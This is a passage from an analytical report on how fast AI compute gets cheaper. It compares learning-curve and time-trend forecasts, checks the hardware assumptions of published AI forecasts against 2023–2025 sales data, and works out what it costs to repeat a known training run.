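Nagy and colleagues tested six rules by hindcasting. They fitted each rule to the data available up to some past date, then compared its forecasts with what happened. The rules were the time trend, Wright's law, Wright's law with a one-year lag, a rule based on annual output (economies of scale), and two combinations.

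Wright's law made the best forecasts, with the time trend close behind. The rule based on annual output did worse at short horizons, which suggests that cumulative output contains some information that annual output lacks. One combined rule, which uses both time and cumulative output, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that it was dropped from the comparison. Putting both variables into one equation may therefore not be a reliable way to separate their effects.

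Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between rules. Nagy and colleagues found that the square root of the error (in powers of ten) starts at 0.16 to 0.19 and grows by about 0.025 a year. A typical ten-year forecast is therefore wrong by a factor of about 1.5, and a typical twenty-year forecast by a factor of about 3.

Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison with 51 technologies and a different statistical model, in which each year's change in cost depends on that year's change in cumulative output. Wright's law beat the time trend only slightly, even though they gave it the true future output, which a real forecaster would have to guess. When one rule's forecast was far off, the other's was usually off in the same direction and by a similar amount. They conclude that the time trend is simpler and almost as accurate for forecasts that assume growth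 continues as before. Wright's law becomes useful when someone can decide how much to produce, provided that producing more lowers costs.

### How forecast error grows with the horizon

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for how far such forecasts should miss. They treat the time trend as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by an average amount plus a random shock, and nothing later reverses the shock. If the forecaster estimates the average from the last m yearly changes (m is a count here, not the rate of decline), the expected squared error after τ years is

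E² = K² (τ + τ²/m)

K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from error in the estimated trend, whose effect on the forecast grows every year. The second term is larger once the forecast horizon is longer than the data series.

A forecaster who also has to estimate K from the same m changes must multiply the result by (m − 1)/(m − 3). This doubles the expected squared error for a series of five changes. With three or fewer changes, the expected squared error is not finite.

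Farmer and Lafond checked the formula against 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, each made from only six years of data. The squared errors grew with the forecast horizon as predicted, but they were about twice the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond could match the observed errors by assuming that a shock in one year tends to carry over into the next. At the longest horizons, progress was on average slightly slower than forecast.

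Epoch AI's sales-weighted series is short, with only two yearly changes. Epoch AI reports that chips bought in 2024 gave 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and that chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more than those bought in 2024. These changes average 53%, and their scatter gives K = 0.31. A standard deviation calculated from two numbers is unreliable, but we can check it against Farmer and Lafond's finding that technologies that improve faster are also more erratic, with K ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 times the yearly rate of decline. For accelerators, this formula gives K ≈ 0.34. The next table uses this value to show the factor by which a forecast would be too high or too low at one standard error, first for the two changes available and then for an imagined series of 18 changes with the same K.

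| Years ahead | Series of 2 yearly changes | Series of 18 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 14 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 155 | 9 |

A growth rate of 53% a year means about 70 times as much compute per dollar after ten years. With an error factor of 14, the one-standard-error range is 5 to 1,000 times. Allowing for shocks that carry over from one year to the next raises the factor to about 23. The series of 18 changes has a much smaller error factor. This is a good reason to prefer a long series for projections, even when a recent one describes today's market more accurately.

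The formula for Wright's law is nearly the same. Lafond and colleagues found that uneven past growth in output shrinks the second term, because it lets the forecaster estimate b more precisely. For DRAM, the reduction is only about 4% if output keeps growing at its past average rate.

### What chipmakers learn from production

Semiconductor factories learn to make fewer faulty chips. When a factory starts making a new chip, as much as 90% of the output can be faulty, but with experience the share can fall below 10%. Throwing away fewer chips lowers the cost of each one sold.

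For years the standard learning rate for chips was 28%. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, traced this number through a government report to a 1974 magazine article and a US Commerce Department study. The Commerce Department had compared average prices with total output, using yearly data for 1964 to 1975 from an investment bank's newsletter, and controlled for nothing else.

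Irwin and Klenow used quarterly shipments from 32 firms for seven generations of DRAM between 1974 and 1992. They had data on prices but not costs, and prices also fall when competition increases. The first firm to sell a new chip has a monopoly, and up to 20 competitors later reduce its margin. They therefore used a model of competition to infer each firm's costs from the market price, the firm's market share and buyers' sensitivity to price. The learning rate averaged 20%, with estimates for individual generations from about 10% to 27%.

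They also measured how much firms learn from each other. A firm learned about three times as much from each additional chip it made as from each one a competitor made. But its competitors together usually made more than three times as many chips as it did, so a typical firm got most of its effective experience from their production. Firms learned as much from foreign competitors as from domestic ones.

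Little of this knowledge carried over to the next generation. Experience with one generation of DRAM had an economically significant effect on the next in only two of seven cases, and several firms entered the market successfully without having made the previous generation. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* reports that firms also lose some of the knowledge they gained when they develop a process in one setting and transfer it to another. It attributes chipmakers' learning to deliberate work on raising yields and cutting costs, not to production volume as such.

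Irwin and Klenow's data also show how easily a learning curve can be confused with a time trend. Adding a time trend to their equation barely changed the average learning rate, but it lowered the rate for the 1-megabit chip from 18% to 1% and raised the rate for the 4-megabit chip from 19% to 32%.

The 37-year DRAM series that Lafond and colleagues used has b = 0.68, a learning rate of 38%. That is about twice the rate Irwin and Klenow found within a single generation, probably because the long series includes the jumps from one design to the next. A curve fitted to several generations of accelerators would also combine improvements in manufacturing with improvements in chip design.

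### ARK's fit for AI hardware

The investment firm ARK published the best-known learning curve for accelerators. *Applying Wright's Law To AI Accelerators* (Downing, 2022) measures output in "relative compute units", where one unit is the performance of an Nvidia K80 from 2014. It estimates the cost of buying a chip and running it for three years, including power and cooling.

| Chip | Year | Relative compute units | Three-year cost | Cost per unit |
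|---|---|---|---|---|
| K80 | 2014 | 1 | $11,408 | $11,408 |
| P100 | 2016 | 3 | $15,840 | $5,280 |
| V100 | 2018 | 12 | $18,408 | $1,601 |
| A100 | 2020 | 38 | $23,544 | $620 |
| H100 | 2022 | 587 | $34,452 | $59 |

Downing estimated production volumes from Nvidia's financial statements, product documents and industry estimates. He found that the cost per unit fell by 37.5% for each doubling of cumulative output, and took this as confirming Wright's law. He also called it "equivalent" to a fall of 48% a year. But five chips, each cheaper per unit than the last, over a period of rapid growth would fit either Wright's law or a steady annual decline, so the data can't confirm one over the other.

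The unit of performance is a bigger weakness, because it counts 8-bit and 32-bit operations equally. Performance rises three- or fourfold with each new chip until the H100, where it rises 15-fold. Without the H100, the cost per unit falls by 38% a year instead of 48%. Much of the jump seems to come from 8-bit arithmetic, which Downing credits with making the H100's tensor cores up to nine times as fast as the previous generation's. His table shows a 230-fold gain in peak speed from the K80 on 32-bit numbers to the H100 on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying each speed by its number of bits reduces the gain to 57-fold. Dividing that by the rise in three-year cost gives a 19-fold gain in performance per dollar, which means the cost per unit fell by about 31% a year.

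ARK's unit has some merit because buyers care how long a training run takes, and faster memory and better links between chips also shorten that time. But a long projection should not count on another one-off gain from number formats with fewer bits.

The price estimates matter less. Downing put the H100 at $19,500, compared with Epoch AI's $30,000 for 2023. Using the higher price changes the yearly fall only from 48% to about 46%.

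Downing then projected that K80-level performance would cost 5 cents in 2030. If the 48% yearly fall since 2014 continued, it would cost about 30 cents, so his projection must assume that output grows even faster than before. If the price falls 37.5% with each doubling of cumulative output, going from $59 to 5 cents takes about 15 doublings, or a 30,000-fold rise in eight years. The price would also have to fall 59% a year, whereas in Epoch AI's data the price of a unit of compute fell by about 38% a year between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. The two figures use different units, so this is only a rough check, but it does not support the projection.

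### A worked fit on recent sales

Epoch AI's sales table has what a learning curve needs, namely prices and quantities. Multiplying each chip's performance per dollar by the money spent on it gives the compute shipped in a quarter. One unit here is the performance of $1 billion worth of H100s at their 2025 price, or about 38,000 chips. In the last quarter of 2023, for example, buyers got

0.65 × 0.19 + 0.82 × 13.38 + 1.43 × 1.95 = 13.9 units

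for $15.5 billion, which makes 0.89 units per billion dollars. The same calculation for every quarter gives shipments of 34.3 units in 2023, 130.6 in 2024 and 406.9 in 2025.

| | Q4 2023 | Q4 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Units per billion dollars | 0.895 | 2.325 |
| Price per unit (billion dollars) | 1.118 | 0.430 |
| Cumulative output since the start of 2023 | 34.3 | 571.8 |

With two points, b is the fall in the logarithm of the price divided by the rise in the logarithm of cumulative output:

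b = ln(1.118/0.430) / ln(571.8/34.3) = 0.955/2.813 = 0.34

The learning rate is 1 − 2^(−0.34), or 21%. This estimate omits accelerators shipped before 2023. If those earlier shipments equalled the 34.3 units shipped in 2023, cumulative output rose from 68.6 to 606.2 units, which is 3.1 doublings instead of 4.1. The same price fall over fewer doublings gives b = 0.44 and a learning rate of 26%.

Lafond and colleagues use a standard method to estimate total output before the first year of data. They assume that output had always grown at its observed rate and divide the first year's output by that rate. Accelerator shipments grew by a factor of 3.44 a year, an increase of 244%, so the earlier stock would be 34.3/2.44, or 14 units, and the learning rate would be 23%.

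All three figures are close to Irwin and Klenow's 20%, which makes them look more convincing than they are.

### Output that contains its own explanation

Compute shipped equals money spent divided by the price of compute. When the price falls, the same money buys more compute, so measured output rises. The fall in price therefore appears on both sides of the learning-curve equation, which relates price to output.

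Suppose that production has no effect on price. The price of compute falls at a rate m because of the calendar alone, and spending grows at a rate s. Output measured in compute then grows at s + m, and fitting Wright's law gives

b = m / (s + m)

As long as spending grows and the price falls, b lies between 0 and 1 and the learning rate between 0 and 50%. In this hypothetical case, b measures only how much of the growth in output came from cheaper compute rather than bigger budgets.

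From the last quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025, quarterly spending grew from $15.5 billion to $60.1 billion and the price per unit fell 2.6-fold. The formula gives b = 0.41 and a "learning rate" of 25%, well within the range of the fits above. It would give about the same result whether or not chipmakers had learned anything from production. ARK's fit, which gives b = 0.68, has the same flaw of putting compute on both axes.

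Counting output in dollars removes the built-in effect and raises the first estimate from 21% to 26%, but dollars are a poor measure of production experience. Counting chips is closer to what Wright did and would probably give an even higher rate, because newer chips cost more each and the number sold has grown more slowly than spending. But it requires treating a small Google TPU and a large Nvidia GPU as the same product.

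A single design is the closest match to Wright's original case. Epoch AI treats the H100 and H200 as one line, whose cumulative shipments grew 4.8-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025 while its inflation-adjusted price fell by 18%. That is a learning rate of about 8%, part of which is due to inflation, so most of the 21% reflects the move to newer products.

### Changing margins and few generations

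Wright's law describes costs, but the sales table contains mostly prices. Both give the same learning rate if sellers keep a constant share of the price as profit, but the rates can differ substantially if that share changes. If a seller's margin rose from 60% to 75% of the price over the two years, its costs fell further than its prices, and a learning rate of 21% measured from prices would be 30% measured from costs. If the margin instead fell from 75% to 60%, the rate measured from costs would be 11%.

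Accelerators have been scarce, and scarcity lets sellers keep cost savings for themselves. Because Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's chips at procurement cost, a shift in purchases towards those chips looks like an improvement in the technology.

With only one change of generation in the data, the result also depends heavily on the dates. Splitting the two years at the third quarter of 2024, just before Blackwell sales began, gives very different results, again with no earlier stock:

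| Period | Doublings of cumulative output | Rise in compute per dollar | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2023 to Q3 2024 | 1.7 | 16% | 8% |
| Q3 2024 to Q4 2025 | 2.3 | 125% | 30% |

A forecaster fitting the curve in late 2024 would have projected slow progress, but very fast progress if they had fitted it a year later. More quarters of data from the same two generations would not help much, because the sample size here is the number of generations.

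### What happens if spending stops growing

The uncertainty about the learning rate does not matter for a projection in which everything continues as before. The 21% fit corresponds to 4.1 doublings in two years and the 26% fit to 3.1, but both give a thousandfold fall in price after about 14.5 years. A simple time trend through the same two points, with compute per dollar growing 61% a year, gives the same result, which is another instance of Sahal's equivalence.

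The rules diverge once output growth changes. Suppose that spending on accelerators stays at its level of late 2025, about $240 billion a year. Under the time trend nothing changes, and compute per dollar rises about 120-fold in ten years. Under Wright's law, buyers get S/C units a year, where S is their constant spending and C is the current price. Working out how that output feeds back into the price gives

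C(t)/C₀ = [1 + (1 − b)(q₀/X₀)t]^(−b/(1−b))

Here q₀ is the annual output at the start, 559 units, and X₀ is the cumulative output at that point. After ten years, compute per dollar has risen only 2.8-fold at the 21% learning rate and 4.1-fold at the 26% rate. A thousandfold rise would take more than 10,000 years. This figure illustrates how heavily the rule depends on growing sales and is not a forecast.

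The truth may well lie between the two. Lafond and colleagues mention an argument that production lowers costs indirectly, because firms that expect large sales invest more in research. That seems plausible for accelerators, where most of the gains come from new designs and revenue pays for them. If so, chip designers would keep improving their products even if spending stayed flat, though probably more slowly than during a boom.

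If Wright's law is even partly causal, the largest developers' budgets help make compute cheaper for everyone else. A small developer waiting for today's frontier models to become affordable would then have to wait longer if the largest developers stopped raising their budgets, which people who expect small developers to catch up often imagine will happen.

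## Checking the hardware assumptions in AI forecasts

Forecasts that use compute requirements to predict when future AI systems will arrive must also assume how fast compute will get cheaper. Several of these forecasts are old enough to check against how much compute buyers got for their money between 2023 and 2025. They differ in whether they tie the price of compute to the date, the number of chips made, or the money spent on research.

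### Cotra's time trend

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, asked when somebody could afford to train an AI that would transform the economy. She estimated the necessary compute from comparisons with brains and evolution, which she called biological anchors. She then projected spending on the largest training run, FLOP per dollar, and algorithmic efficiency.

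She assumed, based on judgement rather than a fit to a dataset, that FLOP per dollar would double every 2.5 years, or grow 32% a year. Epoch AI quotes her explanation that this is slower than Moore's law, which she put at a doubling every one to two years until the mid-2000s, but faster than the doubling every three to four years she saw between 2008 and 2018. Two years later, Epoch AI's fit to data on 470 GPUs gave a doubling time of 2.46 years.

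Her starting level was less accurate. Her spreadsheet assumes that a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, on chips that last two years and run at about a third of their peak speed. Under the same assumptions, an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000 yields about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 16-bit arithmetic, or roughly 10¹⁸ per 2020 dollar. Her figure was therefore too low by a factor of about 2.5, equivalent to more than three years of progress at her rate. By 2022 she had raised it to 3.8 × 10¹⁸, nearly four times too high for an H100.

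Cotra also set a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar. At one doubling every 2.5 years, compute would not get that cheap until the late 2070s, so the ceiling has almost no effect on a projection of ten or twenty years.

Other forecasters expected slower progress. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's inputs with answers from a 2022 tournament for superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. The tournament asked for the lowest price of a billion operations per second on a "widely-used processor" at the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The median answers imply that computing power per dollar doubles every 4.1 years, or grows 18% a year. They may differ from Cotra's forecast partly because the question was not limited to chips used for AI.

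### Davidson's research-driven curve

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) replaces the calendar with research. Its rule is that each doubling of cumulative spending on semiconductor research produces *r* doublings of FLOP per dollar. Davidson estimated *r* by dividing the growth rate of FLOP per dollar by the growth rate of cumulative research spending, adjusted for inflation:

| Period | Growth of FLOP per dollar | Growth of cumulative research | *r* |
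|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2018 | 53% | 7.9% | 6.7 |
| 1970–2008 | 61% | 8.5% | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 23% | 5.4% | 4.3 |
| 2006–2022, GPUs only | 28% | 5.4% | 5.2 |

These are continuous growth rates, so 28% means a gain of 32% after a full year. Davidson used the GPU value, 5.2, as his central estimate. He took the spending data from an economics paper on research productivity and extended it past 2015. For the first three rows, he read FLOP per dollar in 1970, 2008 and 2018 off a chart in Cotra's appendix.

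As with learning curves, the table would look the same if the price had simply fallen over time, regardless of research, while research spending happened to grow. The change after 2008 is slightly more informative, because research and FLOP per dollar both grew more slowly. If *r* had stayed at 7.1, the slower growth in research would have cut the growth of FLOP per dollar from 61% to 38%, about 60% of the actual slowdown. The rest has to come from worse returns to research.

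Davidson's curve can also accelerate. He expects governments and investors to "wake up" to AI's economic potential at some point, and spending on chip research to then grow by 17% a year. He based this rate on loosely similar cases, such as American defence research in the 1950s (15%) and research at Nvidia from 2016 to 2021 (19%). Multiplying 17% by 5.2 gives 88% growth in FLOP per dollar, a doubling about every nine months.

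Growth in compute per dollar reaches that pace slowly, because *r* applies to all research ever done, and one year's spending is a small part of the total. Suppose cumulative research is growing by 5.4% a year when annual spending switches to 17% growth. After ten years, cumulative research is growing by about 12% a year, and compute per dollar has risen about 100-fold. It would have risen 17-fold without the switch, and more than 6,000-fold if the 88% growth had applied from the first day. Davidson worries that his model may be too conservative here, since it leaves out a sudden jump in spending.

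His model also leaves out the possibility that high demand will bid up chip prices, which matters to buyers. It treats "FLOP per dollar" as the performance of a chip.

### The case for faster-than-exponential growth

*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that all such forecasts predict progress that is too slow. It extends a plot by the futurist Ray Kurzweil of computing speed per dollar since 1900. An exponential trend is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but this plot bends upwards, so the doubling time keeps shrinking. The essay's fit puts the doubling time in 2023 at 0.93 years, or growth of 111% a year. Extrapolating the curve to 2030 gives roughly 1,000 times as much compute per dollar, while an ordinary exponential trend gives about 10 times as much.

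The argument for extending the curve is that each type of computing hardware improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off. A study of GPUs alone covers one of these S-shaped curves and misses the jump to the next. The essay's author does not claim to know what will replace the GPU, but would not bet against a trend that has lasted 123 years.

The fit is weak. The curve was drawn by eye through Kurzweil's own band, and a commenter who used to design chips pointed out that recent data curve the opposite way, with growth slowing. Successive 100-fold rises in price-performance took six years from 1997, nine years from 2003, and eleven years up to the 2023 graphics card in the essay's plot. Annual growth therefore fell from about 115% to 67% and then 52%.

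The essay's table lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which is twice its ordinary peak because the figure includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips. The table also lists Nvidia's RTX 4090 at 83 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but another commenter gives its 8-bit speed as about 660 trillion.

A third commenter argued that scarcity hides the true trend because Nvidia reportedly keeps 80–90% of the H100's price as profit, and selling at cost would cut the price of compute about tenfold. Nvidia's accounts suggest a smaller effect. In the year to January 2024, it had $61 billion in revenue and spent $17 billion producing what it sold. Selling everything at that cost would cut prices by a factor of 3.6, or 2.3 if prices also had to cover the $9 billion Nvidia spent on research. Either cut could happen only once, so it would not change the long-run trend.

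The essay's curve implied at least a 4.4-fold gain from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, but buyers got a 2.6-fold gain, according to sales data. Two years is a short test, and a new type of hardware could still bring the trend back to the curve, though there is no sign of one in the chips sold so far.

### Physical limits

In late 2022, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu followed their study of GPU prices with a projection of GPU speed. They found that smaller transistors and more cores explained nearly all past gains, and they assumed that transistors cannot shrink much below the size of a silicon atom. They therefore projected that GPU progress would stop between about 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second on 32-bit numbers, which is only 1.5 to 15 times the speed of an H100.

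The former chip designer who criticised the LessWrong essay doubts that chips will stop improving in the 2030s, but expects slower progress while the industry moves to a new basic design. The projected halt also concerns speed, not price, so factories could still make the same chips more cheaply.

Electricity limits how far falling chip prices can reduce the cost of compute. Running an H100 for two years uses electricity worth about 3% of the chip's price. If chips never became more energy-efficient, even free chips would cut the cost of compute only about 30-fold.

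Cotra's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations per dollar can also be checked against the price of energy. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 4.5 × 10⁷ joules, or 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation. That is about 16,000 times less than an H100 uses at its peak 16-bit speed. Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy for erasing a bit at about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. One of the essay's critics argues that a realistic circuit needs over 100 times the thermal energy *kT*, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, to overcome random noise. At that level, Cotra's ceiling would allow about 110 bit erasures per operation. An ordinary multiplication circuit probably needs more, so her ceiling looks too high unless power becomes much cheaper or chips work differently.

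For small developers, when progress slows matters more than the final ceiling. If compute per dollar grows by 30% a year from late 2026 and then stops in 2035, it will have risen about 11-fold. A developer with a thousandth of the leader's budget would still be far from affording the models the leader trains today, unless better algorithms made up the difference.

### Which forecasts ran high or low

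For AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, Romeo Dean projected the world's stock of AI compute. He combined a 35% yearly gain in speed per square millimetre of chip with 65% yearly growth in the area of chips produced, which gives 2.2-fold growth a year. Epoch AI finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. New sales and total stock are different measures, but his projection seems slightly low. The forecast does not use dollars, and a change in Nvidia's prices would not affect either of Dean's factors, so it cannot show whether a follower's dollar buys more compute.

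The table sets the assumed rates beside three versions of the measured one.

| Forecast or measurement | What drives the curve | Gain per year | Ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Judgement by date | 18% | 5 times |
| Davidson, 2023, at the start | Cumulative research | 26% | 10 times |
| Cotra, 2020 | Time | 32% | 16 times |
| AI 2027, 2025 | Time; speed per area, not per dollar | 35% | 20 times |
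| LessWrong essay, 2023 | Time, accelerating | 111%, rising | Not constant |
| Downing (ARK), 2022, to 2030 | Cumulative output | 142% | Projected to 2030 only |
| Measured 2023–2025, newest chips in 8-bit | | 30% | 14 times |
| Measured 2023–2025, first to last quarter | | 40% | 29 times |
| Measured 2023–2025, fitted line | | 49% | 54 times |

Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts were too low compared with the fitted 49%. Counting the newest Nvidia chips at their 8-bit speed lowers that figure to 30%, which their forecasts roughly matched. Much of their apparent error comes from the number format, and some comes from fitting a line to a period with one large change of chip generation. They got the underlying pace of the chips roughly right. Downing's forecast was too high, also partly because of number formats, and partly because he expected output to grow even faster.

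Over the longer run, higher prices have offset part of the gain in chip performance. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but performs roughly 200 times as well, giving 37 times the performance per dollar. At the GB300's 8-bit speed, the performance gain is about 118-fold, so 4-bit arithmetic contributes the remaining factor of 1.7. Over nine years, the chips improved by about 70% a year and the switch to 4 bits added 6% a year, while higher prices took away 17% a year. Multiplied together, these changes raised performance per dollar by 49% a year. The 70% includes a one-time gain from tensor cores, which the P100 lacked.

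Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reviews the same forecasts, using a 2025 comparison by John Crox of Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's data. It finds Cotra and Davidson "pretty close" on both spending and FLOP per dollar. They expected effective compute (compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency) to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. About three-quarters of that error, on a logarithmic scale, came from algorithms, which improved by 200% a year instead of the expected 30%. Longer training runs, which both forecasters left out, explain some of the rest. With Epoch AI's numbers, Davidson's model predicts artificial general intelligence in 2030 instead of 2043.

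Crox brought the model's hardware growth into line with the data by raising the model's growth in research inputs, so the agreement is a result of calibration. For compute per dollar to grow by 49% a year with *r* at 5.2, cumulative research would have to grow by 7.7% a year. The rate in Davidson's data is 5.4%, and nobody in this debate has shown that research grew at the higher rate.

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued earlier that Cotra's whole model was a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law continues. Astral Codex Ten replies that this barely mattered, because Moore's law now seems likely to hold until AI reaches the level she was forecasting. Small developers can't rely on that reply, because they need compute to keep getting cheaper for years after the leaders have trained a model at that level.

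### How the error compounds

If compute per dollar grows by 30% a year, a developer who still spends $1 million a year will be able to buy in ten years what $14 million buys today. At the 40% that Gundlach and colleagues assume, the figure is $29 million, and at 49% it is $54 million. The highest figure is almost four times the lowest, a difference that takes more than five years of growth at 30% to make up. After twenty years, the highest is 15 times the lowest.

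Most forecasts leave out this range. Astral Codex Ten quotes Hobbhahn's complaint that Cotra's model treats the halving time of compute prices as a single fixed value instead of a distribution that changes over time. Similarly, Epoch AI's later projection of how many large models developers will train varies investment across its three scenarios but uses the same hardware price-performance in all of them. That may be reasonable over a few years, when spending has the larger effect. But for a small developer with a constant budget, the forecast depends entirely on the assumed fall in prices.

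### When leaders' purchases lower the price

A leader's purchases help followers only if the money pays for research or production experience that makes chips cheaper. Followers must also be able to buy those chips, and the seller must pass on some of the saving.

Davidson's numbers can be used to estimate roughly how much chip purchases could lower the price of compute by funding research. The semiconductor industry spends about $70 billion a year on research. If that adds 5.4% to cumulative research spending, the total is about $1.3 trillion. Buyers spent $196 billion on AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI's sales data. If sellers put 15% of that into research, the share of revenue Nvidia spent in the year to January 2024, they added $29 billion, or 2.3% of the cumulative total. With *r* at 5.2, this would make compute about 12% cheaper per year than it would otherwise have been. The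 estimate assumes that AI chip research is as productive as chip research in general, and it is also uncertain because *r* is.

A very large buyer would have reason to fund research directly. Davidson points out that if a company plans to spend $1 trillion on compute for one training run, spending $500 billion to double FLOP per dollar is worth it. Followers would benefit too, unless the company kept the resulting chips for itself.

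Followers also have some protection under the research-driven curve if the leaders stop expanding. If annual research spending stays flat, cumulative research still grows by more than half in ten years, and compute per dollar rises about 9-fold, compared with 17-fold if spending keeps growing. Under Wright's law, flat sales allowed only a 2.8- to 4.1-fold rise. The difference arises because the accumulated research is large and mostly predates the AI boom, while most of the AI compute ever sold is recent.

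The direct evidence for such spillovers comes from older chips. Irwin and Klenow found that memory makers got most of their effective experience from competitors' production, although little of that experience carried over to the next generation of chips. For accelerators, the evidence so far shows only that spending and price-performance rose together.

In the short run, large purchases can also raise prices, because new chip factories take about two to five years to build. Spending on the H100 and H200 nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, yet the price Epoch AI uses for them fell only from $30,000 to $28,000. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Publications* page still described demand for AI chips as outstripping supply. While that lasts, a leader's order takes chips that a follower might have bought, and the follower waits years for any benefit from the research that the order funds.

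## Working out what it costs to repeat a known model

A price for compute becomes a training cost in one division:

cost = operations needed / delivered operations per dollar

A chip's delivered operations per dollar equal its peak speed times its utilisation, divided by the price of running it per unit of time. Suppose a developer wants to repeat GPT-4's training run, which took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, on H100s that reach 40% of their peak speed. Each chip delivers 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3,600, or 1.4 × 10¹⁸, operations an hour, so the run takes 14.7 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $3 per chip-hour, it costs $44 million.

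Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes two ways to count the operations. The first uses the model's architecture and the amount of training data, as in the rule of 6 × parameters × tokens. The second multiplies the number of chips by their speed, their utilisation and the training time, which helps when a developer discloses its hardware but not the model's size. Any error in the assumed utilisation changes the second count proportionally, so assuming 40% when the truth was 20% doubles it.

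### Owning the chips or renting them

A developer that owns its chips still has them after the training run, so charging the whole purchase price to one model would be wrong. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, charge only the value that the hardware loses during the run. They assume that it loses value as fast as new chips improve, at 0.14 orders of magnitude (about 28%) a year:

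start value = acquisition cost / e^(0.14 × ln 10 × years since the chip became available)

training cost ≈ start value × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

Multiplying the $30,000 price of an H100 by 1.64 to cover the rest of the server and by 1.23 for the network between servers gives about $60,500. If training starts a year after the chip comes to market, that hardware is worth $43,800, and each hour of training uses up $1.61 of its value per chip. Repeating GPT-4 then costs $24 million in hardware. Electricity adds about $1 million, assuming 700 watts per chip, 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and 20% extra for cooling and power distribution.

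Renting the same chips costs $44 million because the price also covers the provider's building, financing and profit. Cottier and colleagues found a similar ratio across frontier models, with rental prices giving about twice the amortised cost on average. The two methods give similar growth rates, 2.5-fold and 2.4-fold a year since 2016, so either is good enough for measuring a trend. But comparing a renter's cost in 2019 with an owner's cost in 2026 would wrongly attribute a halving of cost to cheaper hardware, when it came from switching methods.

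The amortised figure depends on how fast the hardware is assumed to lose value, and recent prices don't match that assumption. The formula implies that an H100 loses nearly half its value in two years, but the price Epoch AI uses for a new one fell only 13% between 2023 and 2025. The method also leaves out interest on the money used to buy the hardware.

Most small developers have to rent hardware, because buying it costs far more than the amortised cost of a training run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, while the amortised cost of the final run, which covers energy and the share of the hardware's value used up, was $40 million. Repeating GPT-4 in 90 days would take about 6,800 H100s at once, which would cost roughly $410 million including servers and network.

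### Failed runs and staff

These figures cover one successful training run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning bring total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. Pay for research staff, including equity, made up 29% to 49% of the full development cost of the four models they studied. Applying both ranges to the $25 million run above gives a total project cost of about $40 million to $200 million. A developer who already knows the training method can probably skip many of the experiments, but still has to pay people who can run a large cluster.

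For smaller models, the full cost can be a much larger multiple of the cost of one training run. *The Cost of Training NLP Models*, a 2020 overview based partly on internal data from the company AI21 Labs, put one run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model at $80,000 and the full bill at up to $1.6 million, assuming two configurations with ten runs each. Nobody repeats a frontier run twenty times, and the overview recommends experimenting on smaller models first.

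Published costs for the same model can therefore differ widely. *Report on frontier model training* puts GPT-4 at half a billion dollars, partly because leaks indicated that OpenAI spent over $400 million on compute and data in 2022. That is more than 12 times the $40 million for the final run, a difference as large as the saving from nine or ten years of 30% annual gains in computing per dollar. Costs from two dates can only show how much cheaper a model has become if both figures include the same things.

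### Splitting a fall in cost

Suppose hardware makes each operation H times cheaper and all other improvements together cut the operations a buyer has to pay for by a factor of A. The cost falls by F = H × A, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln F = ln H + ln A

The hardware share of the cost reduction is ln H / ln F, where H is the factor by which hardware prices fell and F is the factor by which the total cost fell. Splitting the dollars saved instead gives an answer that depends on the order in which the reductions are counted. For example, the ImageNet classifier cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The fourfold fall in chip prices saved $750 of the $995 if it came first, but only $15 if it came after everything else had cut the cost to $20. On the logarithmic scale, the hardware share is ln 4 / ln 200, or 26%, in either order.

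The fourfold gain assumes a doubling every two years. Hardware explains 20% of the fall in cost at the slower measured rate of 30% a year, and 30% at the faster rate of 49%. The result is similar for language models over a shorter period. Pilz and colleagues report that the company Mosaic claimed in 2022 to match GPT-3 for a tenth of what GPT-3 cost in 2020. Two years of cheaper chips at the same two rates would account for 23% to 35% of that tenfold drop.

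The factor A is a residual, so along with better algorithms it includes the effects of better training data, higher utilisation and a cheaper cloud provider, unless the analyst measures these other effects separately.

### How fast algorithms improve

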